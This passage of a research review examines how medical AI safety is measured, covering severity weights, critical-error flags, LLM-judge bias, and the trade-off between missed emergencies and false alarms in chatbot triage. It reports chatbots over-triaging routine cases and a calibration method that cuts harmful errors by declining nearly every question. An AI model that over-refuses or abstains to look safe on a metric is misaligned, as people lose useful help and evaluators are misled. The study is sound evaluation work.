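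The labels are another source of uncertainty. A second radiologist, who was less experienced and did not see the original labels, agreed with the first on only 59.8% of the high-risk labels. The first radiologist had called a third of the options high-risk, so someone who labelled none of them high-risk would have agreed with him 67% of the time. The disagreement was systematic, because the second radiologist generally applied a lower threshold for risk. Comparisons between conditions may still hold, but the absolute rates depend on whose labels the study uses.

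### How should a score reflect severity?

A yes-or-no label for high risk treats a delayed scan and a fatal dose alike. Severity weights can distinguish them, but someone has to set the weights, and a weighted total can still hide the worst error.

#### Weights from keywords

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025), in *MedBayes-Lite*, assign severity by keyword. Words such as "treat", "diagnosis" or "acute" give an exam question a weight of 3.0, laboratory terms give 2.0, and a question that matches no other rule gets 1.0. The weights enter a Clinical Uncertainty Score:

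$$\text{CUS} = \sum_b \big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big| \times P(b) \times w(b)$$

Here $b$ is a group of answers with similar confidence, $P(b)$ is its share of all answers, and $w(b)$ is its severity weight. Without the weights, this is the ordinary expected calibration error. A second measure counts harmful overconfident errors, which are wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 and a severity of at least 2.5.

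Keyword rules are easy to apply and anyone can check them, but the weights they assign depend more on wording than on danger. A question about first-line treatment for mild acne would get the maximum weight. A message that says "my chest feels tight and my left arm aches" would get the minimum, because it contains none of the published example keywords. Hossain and colleagues present the categories as heuristics, not as clinical truth. Their scale is also narrow, because the most severe error counts only three times as much as the least severe.

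Across 739 combinations of model, method and risk category, the weighted score had a correlation of 0.88 with the rate of harmful overconfident errors. The same keyword weights help define both quantities, so this correlation is weaker support for the score than it appears. A stronger test would compare the score with clinicians' ratings of harm.

A model can also reduce its count of harmful errors by losing confidence in all its answers. MedBayes-Lite adds calibration and abstention to an existing model without retraining it. For BioBERT, a small medical language model, it reduced harmful overconfident errors on licensing-exam questions from 21.7% to zero. But at a slightly lower confidence threshold of 0.7, the share of questions the system still answered fell from 48.6% to 0.2%, or about two of the 973 questions. A rate of harmful errors therefore means little unless the evaluator also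 reports how often the model answers.

#### A high total can hide a dangerous pattern

Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMTB-Audit*, weight kinds of failure instead of individual questions. Their benchmark has 500 invented lung-cancer cases, each with a proposed treatment that a model must classify as supported, partially supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The safety score is

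$$100 \times \big(0.30\,(1-R_{\text{miss}}) + 0.20\,F_{\text{abs}} + 0.20\,R_{\text{info}} + 0.15\,C_{\text{drug}} + 0.10\,C_{\text{variant}} + 0.05\,C_{\text{caveat}}\big)$$

where $R_{\text{miss}}$ is the share of unsupported treatments that the model approves and $F_{\text{abs}}$ measures how well it refers cases to a human. The other four terms are the shares of cases it declines to approve when information is missing, the drug is wrong, the genetic finding doesn't justify treatment, or the proposal omits an important caveat.

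GPT-4o with a checklist prompt scored 90.1, but it misjudged all 60 cases with a missing caveat. In these cases the drug matched the tumour, but an oncologist needed to review the plan because the patient was in poor condition or had already had extensive treatment. The model approved 31 outright and rejected the other 29 as unsupported.

Those 31 approvals lowered the score by only 2.6 points, because the caveat term has a weight of 0.05. The 29 rejections lost no points, because that term counts any label except "supported" as a catch. Approving all 60 would have lowered the score by just five points. Ashrafi and colleagues also built a rule-based auditor that mislabelled only 6.7% of these cases, yet its total score of 92.4 was barely higher. The ranking of systems stayed the same when they varied each weight by 0.05, but a stable ranking doesn't show that a system with a high score is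 safe.

#### A flag that good work can't cancel

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) keeps the most serious errors out of the total score. Evaluators write down the safety requirements for each case before reading any responses. A response that breaks a critical requirement receives a separate flag, which no other score can cancel.

An invented example with the chest-pain patient shows the difference. Response A explains everything well but advises rest at home. Response B sends the patient to the emergency department, but its explanation is mediocre.

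| Criterion | Maximum | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate medical facts | 30 | 30 | 21 |
| Useful questions | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Clear reasoning | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Communication | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Right level of urgency | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| **Total** | **100** | **85** | **74** |
| **Critical-error flag** | – | **Yes** | **No** |

The total ranks A first, although A could kill the patient. A larger weight on urgency would correct this case, but other scores could still outweigh a different critical error. The flag avoids this problem because nothing else can offset a flagged error. Measuring CVaR across cases wouldn't solve the problem, because CVaR is calculated from each case's score, which may already hide the error.

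The proposed rubric also caps some scores. A model that fails to ask an essential question can get at most 2 out of 5 for information seeking, however many useful but less important questions it asks. This would catch such omissions even when the response contains nothing harmful.

Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether different raters apply the rubric consistently or whether its scores predict anything clinically useful. The flag also depends on a good list of requirements for every case, and it doesn't make rare errors easier to count.

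### How much does the result depend on the judge?

The choice of judge can change the measured size of a safety gain by a factor of two. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) tested a prompt, without training the models. It contained instructions to list the evidence they had and lacked, then to avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if the information was insufficient. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each answered 300 clinical cases with this prompt and with an ordinary one.

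The outcome was "unsafe overconfidence", roughly a definite diagnosis or plan without enough information to support it. Unlike RadSaFE-200's measure, it is judged from the wording of a single response. The main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, flagged it in 49.3% of responses with the ordinary prompt and 24.7% with the new one, a reduction of 24.7 points when calculated before rounding. Claude Sonnet 5's scores for the same pairs showed a reduction of 13.1 points.

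When the two judges disagreed, GPT-5.4-nano was almost always the one that rated the response unsafe. Of the 3,534 responses that both scored, GPT-5.4-nano alone rated 1,147 unsafe, and Sonnet alone rated 15 unsafe. The paper's definition of "unsafe" may be part of the problem. In one place, a response counts as unsafe only if it both hides its uncertainty and fails to ask for missing information. In another, either failure seems to be enough. GPT-5.4-nano also rated 64% of ordinary-prompt responses unsafe on diagnostic cases that contained full information.

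#### What the clinicians found

Three physicians reviewed samples without knowing the model, the prompt or the judges' verdicts. Afrasyab excluded one physician's ratings of the disputed responses because those ratings looked templated. The other two physicians could assess 46 responses that GPT-5.4-nano had rated unsafe and Sonnet had rated safe, and they agreed with Sonnet on all 46.

In a separate sample of 120 responses, physicians labelled 6.7% unsafe by majority vote, while GPT-5.4-nano labelled 44% unsafe. If that sample was split evenly between the two prompts, even a prompt that eliminated every unsafe response would have reduced the physician-labelled unsafe rate by only about 13 points. Eight unsafe responses are too few for a precise estimate, but a true reduction of 24.7 points looks unlikely.

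A third sample contained more unsafe responses because Afrasyab chose cases with missing information and included prompts that forced models to commit to an answer. GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six responses that the physicians considered unsafe, but also 45% of the safe ones.

That false-alarm rate can't have been the same for both prompts across the main study. If the judge always flagged 45% of safe responses, it would have flagged at least 45% with the new prompt even if every response was safe, but it flagged only 24.7%. The judge must therefore give fewer false alarms on some kinds of response, plausibly those that openly discuss missing evidence. Some of the measured safety gain could then come from fewer false alarms rather than fewer unsafe responses.

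The cautious prompt still seems to have changed behaviour. Afrasyab tested two other prompts with the same section headings. On the same subset of cases, GPT-5.4-nano flagged 22.9% of responses with the cautious prompt, 37.7% with a neutral version and 79.8% with a version that told the model to commit to an answer. The headings alone can't explain differences that large. The cautious prompt also helped according to both AI judges, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

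A fixed correction wouldn't repair the scores, because the gap between the judges varied by model. Gemini 3.5 Flash's unsafe rate was 54 points higher with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge than with Sonnet, but Grok 4.3's was only about 5 points higher. A similar bias could distort a comparison of a model before and after training if training changes its style. The risk is greater when the judge also supplies the training signal, as the cost model did for RePO.

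An oversensitive judge can still save clinicians work if it misses very few unsafe responses, because they can concentrate on the responses it flags (888 of 2,400 in the main study) and check a random sample of the rest. But catching six out of six unsafe responses is weak evidence that it misses few, because the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 61% to 100%. To show that it misses fewer than 5%, it would have to catch 59 unsafe responses without a miss. At the rate in the third sample, clinicians would have to read about 650 responses to find that many.

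## What does caution in critical cases cost in ordinary ones?

The main drawback of caution is more false alarms, and the number per avoided miss rises as emergencies become rarer. In the worked example below, there are about 29 false alarms for each miss avoided. Training for caution can also make a model worse at telling emergencies from minor complaints. A designer can often reduce false alarms after training by changing a threshold, but restoring the model's ability to distinguish cases is harder.

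### When is escalation worth it?

Suppose a patient has a chance $p$ of having an emergency. A needless escalation costs $C_{\text{false}}$ and a missed emergency costs $C_{\text{miss}}$. Escalating then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, and not escalating has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

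If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. It rises to 9% if a miss is only ten times as bad as a false alarm, and falls to 0.1% if it is a thousand times as bad. For patients at the 2% threshold, 50 of every 51 escalations will be needless, but they are still worth making if a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms.

A miss should be weighted only by the harm that escalation would have prevented. If the emergency department could prevent half the harm, the ratio falls from 50 to 25 and the threshold rises to 3.8%.

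The rule also needs probabilities that match the patients the model will see, and training on extra emergencies can distort them. Suppose emergencies make up half of the training cases but only 2% of real patients, and the model's probabilities are accurate for the training data. A patient whom the model places at the 2% threshold then has a real chance of an emergency of about 1 in 2,450. Without a correction, the model would send in many people who are almost certainly well.

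### How many false alarms does each avoided miss cost?

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 20 have emergencies. A more cautious model raises detection of those emergencies from 70% to 95% (from 14 patients to 19), but it also raises false alarms from 5% to 20% of the ordinary cases (from 49 patients to 196).

| | Less cautious | More cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | 6 | 1 |
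| False alarms | 49 | 196 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 22% | 9% |
| Total cost, if a miss costs 10 false alarms | 109 | 206 |
| Total cost, if a miss costs 50 | 349 | 246 |
| Total cost, if a miss costs 100 | 649 | 296 |

The change avoids five misses but adds 147 false alarms, or 29.4 for each miss avoided. It is therefore worthwhile if a miss is considered 50 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is considered only 10 times as bad.

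The share of emergencies matters just as much. If that share is $\pi$, the number of extra false alarms per avoided miss is

$$\frac{0.15\,(1-\pi)}{0.25\,\pi}$$

| Share of patients with an emergency | Extra false alarms per miss avoided | Share of the cautious model's alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 599 | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 119 | 2% |
| 2% | 29 | 9% |
| 10% | 5 | 35% |

At a cost ratio of 50, the change is worthwhile only if more than about 1.2% of patients have an emergency. The same model could suit a hospital's urgent phone line but be far too cautious for a general health chatbot.

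### More caution or less ability?

A model can become more cautious by escalating at a lower estimated chance of an emergency, without changing how well it distinguishes emergencies from ordinary cases. But training can also change that ability. For example, a model that learns to escalate whenever a message mentions chest pain may stop using the details that distinguish a heart attack from a strained muscle.

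A single result doesn't separate these effects. Suppose a model gives each patient an urgency score, and the scores of emergencies and ordinary cases follow two bell curves of equal width. If the model detects 70% of emergencies with 5% false alarms, lowering its threshold until false alarms reach 20% raises detection to about 91%. A retrained model that detects 85% with 20% false alarms has therefore lost ability, even though it looks safer than the original at its old threshold. On the same assumption, the more cautious model in the example, which detects 95%, has gained ability.

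Evidence from current chatbots suggests that much of their excess caution comes from where they set their thresholds. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 invented psychiatric cases that called for routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, or immediate assessment. Together, the chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Of their 786 errors, 763 were too urgent. They recommended overly urgent care for 54% of the routine cases and 80% of those that needed assessment within a week.

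Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, which is consistent with a tradeoff. But the chatbots ranked the cases by urgency about equally well, even though their accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%. They differed mainly in where they set the cutoffs between urgency levels.

For each chatbot, Weilnhammer and colleagues then fitted a relabelling rule that could shift its answers up or down the scale but not reorder them. They tested the rules on newly written messages about the same cases. Average accuracy rose from 51% to 68%, and none of the 13 chatbots still available detected fewer emergencies. Much of the over-triage was therefore unnecessary for detecting those emergencies.

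The result has two weaknesses. The rules have been tested on new wording but not on new cases. The measure of detection counts only recommendations for immediate assessment, so it would stay the same if a rule changed "within 24 to 48 hours" to "within a week", even though patients whose emergencies the chatbot had missed would get worse advice.

Some of the apparent over-triage also reflected disagreement about the right answer. Fifty clinicians rated the cases independently, and any two of them agreed only 63% of the time. On the cases with a clear majority view, the over-triage rate was 36% by the original labels but 23% by the clinicians' labels.

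### ChatGPT Health was both too cautious and not cautious enough

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health feature for consumers. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as laboratory results. They put each of the 60 vignettes to the system in 16 variants, which changed details such as the patient's race or added a friend who played down the symptoms. This produced 960 responses. Half of the vignettes had a single correct level of urgency, with these results:

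| Correct advice | Vignettes | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The paper's supplement lists accuracy of 35% for the mildest cases and 48% for emergencies, so the error rates are about 65% and 52%. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) mistakenly presents 35% and 48% as error rates, whereas Pulse correctly gives the 35% as accuracy.

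Making ChatGPT Health uniformly more cautious would help with emergencies but cause more false alarms. It may still rank patients well, though, because the scale has three boundaries and the two kinds of error occur at opposite ends. A system that ranked every patient perfectly but avoided both extreme answers would make the same errors. It would need a lower threshold for sending patients to the emergency department and a higher one for sending them to a doctor at all.

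Including measurements in the mildest cases also reduced over-triage, from 95.3% to 34.4%. Missed emergencies rose from 46.9% to 56.2%, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Greater sensitivity alone would not fix the system's crisis banner, which links to a suicide helpline. The banner appeared in 23 of 32 responses to a scenario in which a suicidal patient had no method in mind, but in only 16 of 96 responses to the three scenarios in which the patient had thought of one.

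#### How solid is the emergency figure?

The 52% miss rate comes from 33 misses in 64 responses, but those responses cover only two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounts for 28 of the misses. During peer review, Ramaswamy and colleagues added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Pooling the two sets gives a miss rate of 17%, but that figure depends just as heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. One reviewer objected that 960 responses overstated the size of the test, because most of the variants barely changed the answers.

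According to Digital Health Insights, OpenAI objected that it designed the product for conversations in which users add details in reply to follow-up questions. The test required a one-letter answer and told the system not to wait for clarification. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, but argued that real performance was unlikely to be better because their vignettes were clearer and more complete than real messages.

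In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format matters. They gave six other models the 60 vignettes without the variants. The table shows the rate of missed emergencies on the same four vignettes.

| How the models received and answered the case | Missed emergencies |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter required | 17% |
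| Rewritten as a patient might put it, answer in prose | 50% |
| The same rewritten message, one letter required | 21% |

Every prose answer that counted as a miss was categorised as advising care within 24 to 48 hours. Many of these answers recommended same-day care, and a trip to the emergency department if a test result was bad or a symptom returned. Two AI judges had to reduce each answer to a single letter. A physician who reviewed some of the answers also doubted that the asthma patient needed the emergency department.

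These results make the 52% a less reliable estimate of what happens to real patients. They don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test the product. An earlier version of their paper blamed the format instead of the models, but they have since narrowed that claim. The models give a new answer in each format, so the advice may change as well as the scoring. Their rewritten messages also don't show that real wording consistently makes models worse. Across all 60 vignettes, accuracy fell from 82% to 79% when the models answered in prose but rose to 84% when they had to choose a letter.

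Neither study isolates the effect of training. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested one product over a few days and didn't compare it with an earlier or differently trained version. They suggest that training data may contain too few cases at the extremes, but they didn't test this. Weilnhammer and colleagues only speculate that safety training made the chatbots they tested over-triage.

### A small loss in total benefit can prevent much individual harm

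False alarms are one drawback of caution. Another arises when a treatment is best on average but makes some people worse off. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) define an action as harmful to someone if it leaves them worse off than a reference action would have. This definition is counterfactual because only one of the two outcomes ever happens.

Their example has four patients who receive either surgery or medication at each of two stages.

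| Policy | Total benefit | Average harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery at both stages | 18 + 12 = 30 | 1/2 |
| Surgery first, then medication | 18 + 11 = 29 | 1/4 |

The second policy gives up one point of benefit in 30 and halves the rate of harm. The harm rates imply that second-stage surgery would leave two of the four patients worse off than medication, so the price is half a point for each harm avoided. Li, Wu and Shi put this trade into the reward by subtracting a penalty:

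$$R = Y - \beta \cdot \text{HR}$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, HR is the chance that the action harms the patient, and $\beta$ is the weight on harm, not the KL coefficient. In the example, the second policy scores higher if $\beta$ exceeds 0.5.

The patients who would have gained from second-stage surgery lose more in total than the others gain, but the definition doesn't count their loss as harm. Whether that is right depends on whether a doctor has a stronger duty to avoid causing injury than to provide a benefit. Defenders of "do no harm" would say the duty to avoid injury is stronger, while someone who cares only about total welfare would choose surgery both times.

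If the reference action in triage is sending the patient home, then sending home someone with a heart attack has a harm rate of zero, because the action is the same as the reference. A designer who wants to prevent missed emergencies would have to use escalation as the reference.

Li, Wu and Shi also applied the method to synthetic records of 8,916 patients with HIV. They had to assume how strongly a patient's outcomes under two treatments are correlated, because this cannot be estimated from data. With that correlation set to zero, they estimated the following.

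| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the records | 3.35 | 0.383 |
| Trained for outcome alone | 6.06 | 0.268 |
| Harm penalty of 3 | 5.32 | 0.122 |
| Harm penalty of 5 | 5.11 | 0.081 |
| Harm penalty of 7 | 5.10 | 0.065 |

The penalty of 5 cut the harm rate by 70% and the average outcome by 16%, a larger loss than the paper implies by calling the outcome "comparable". Outcome minus three times the harm rate is 4.96 for the policy trained with a penalty of 3 and 5.26 for the policy that ignored harm. By that weighting, the penalty seems to have lowered the outcome by more than the reduction in harm justified. Estimation error could explain this, as could training that gives less weight to later months. Either way, the table doesn't establish exactly how much the outcome falls when harm is reduced.

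### Is safety free?

Some methods appear to make models safer without reducing their performance. Risk-Averse RLHF reportedly improved scores over all prompts, and Rectified Policy Optimization made one small chat model more helpful as well as safer. The argument for expecting a trade-off is that adding a constraint can never raise the highest achievable reward, because an unconstrained optimiser could reach the same policy.

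Both claims can be true, because the argument concerns the best possible policy, which real training rarely finds. In the HIV table, every penalised policy beats the recorded treatment on both outcome and harm, so the safety penalty appears to sacrifice no benefit. But the same policies achieve less benefit than the policy trained for outcome alone.

A model is on the safety–usefulness frontier if no available model does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. A model that falls short of the frontier can gain on both measures, while a model already on it can gain on one only by losing on the other. Weilnhammer and colleagues' results include both situations in the cases where clinicians clearly agreed.

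| Chatbot | Routine cases rated correctly (18) | Emergencies rated correctly (29) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 97% |

Switching from Llama 4 Maverick to any of the others improves both columns. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Gemini 3.1 Pro gets five more routine cases right but misses one more emergency. If those rates held for 1,000 patients with 20 emergencies and 980 routine cases, the switch would spare almost 400 patients from over-triage for each extra missed emergency. If a missed emergency is weighted 50 times as heavily as an over-triage, the switch would be worthwhile. But the two models differ by only one emergency out of 29, which is far too little evidence for a real choice.

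These are also different models, so the table can't show how much a training method reduces performance on ordinary cases. To measure this, researchers would need to train the same starting model at several penalty strengths, with several runs at each, and plot performance on ordinary cases against performance on critical ones. They could then compare methods at the same false-alarm rate. Drawing such a curve would take little compute with a model that takes its risk level as an input, like the one with an adjustable $\alpha$.

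The curve also shows when a compromise between two models is worse than choosing between them at random. Assigning each patient to one of the two models in the false-alarm example by coin toss would give 82.5% detection with 12.5% false alarms. A new method that detects 80% with the same false-alarm rate is worse than this, even though its results fall between theirs. A weighted total such as the one in OpenMTB-Audit would hide the problem, because it fixes the relative weights of the errors in advance and reports a single number.

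### Is the price worth paying?

The argument for accepting more false alarms is that misses are more harmful and harder to correct. A needless visit takes hours and costs money, while a missed heart attack can kill. A clinician can correct a false alarm the same day, but may never see a patient whom the model sends home. The choice can also be clear without a precise estimate of how much worse a miss is. In the 1,000-patient example, the more cautious model is better whether a miss is 40 or 400 times as bad as a false alarm.

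A second check can lower the total cost. Suppose a nurse calls every patient the cautious model flags, and each call costs a tenth as much as a needless visit. If the calls clear 80% of the false alarms but also wrongly clear 5% of the real ones, the total cost at a ratio of 50 falls from 246 to about 158. Asking the patient another question can also help, although in Murphy and Saenz's diagnostic task many of the extra questions went to people with mild conditions.

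The first objection to caution is the harm that false alarms do to the people who receive them. Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, notes in *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies*, a post on her blog You Can Know Things, that needless appointments burden an overstretched health system and take time and money that patients may not have. Each false alarm also does more harm as the number of false alarms rises. One extra visit to a quiet emergency department does little damage, but 147 could delay treatment for someone who is seriously ill. The threshold formula misses this effect because it treats $C_{\text{false}}$ as fixed.

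Alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings because so many are false, can cancel the safety benefit of caution. The more cautious model in the example flags 19 of the 20 emergencies, but only 9% of its alarms are real, compared with 22% for the less cautious model. If clinicians act on every alarm from the less cautious model but dismiss just over a quarter of the real alarms from the more cautious one, they treat no more emergencies than before. Patients can tire of warnings too. When given no measurements, ChatGPT Health told people to see a doctor in 95% of the cases that needed only monitoring at home, and advice that uniform does little to help a worried person decide what to do.

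Needless refusals do similar harm, since people with harmless questions lose a useful answer and may turn to a worse source. In an emergency, a bare refusal is more dangerous than a false alarm, which at least directs the patient to someone who can help.
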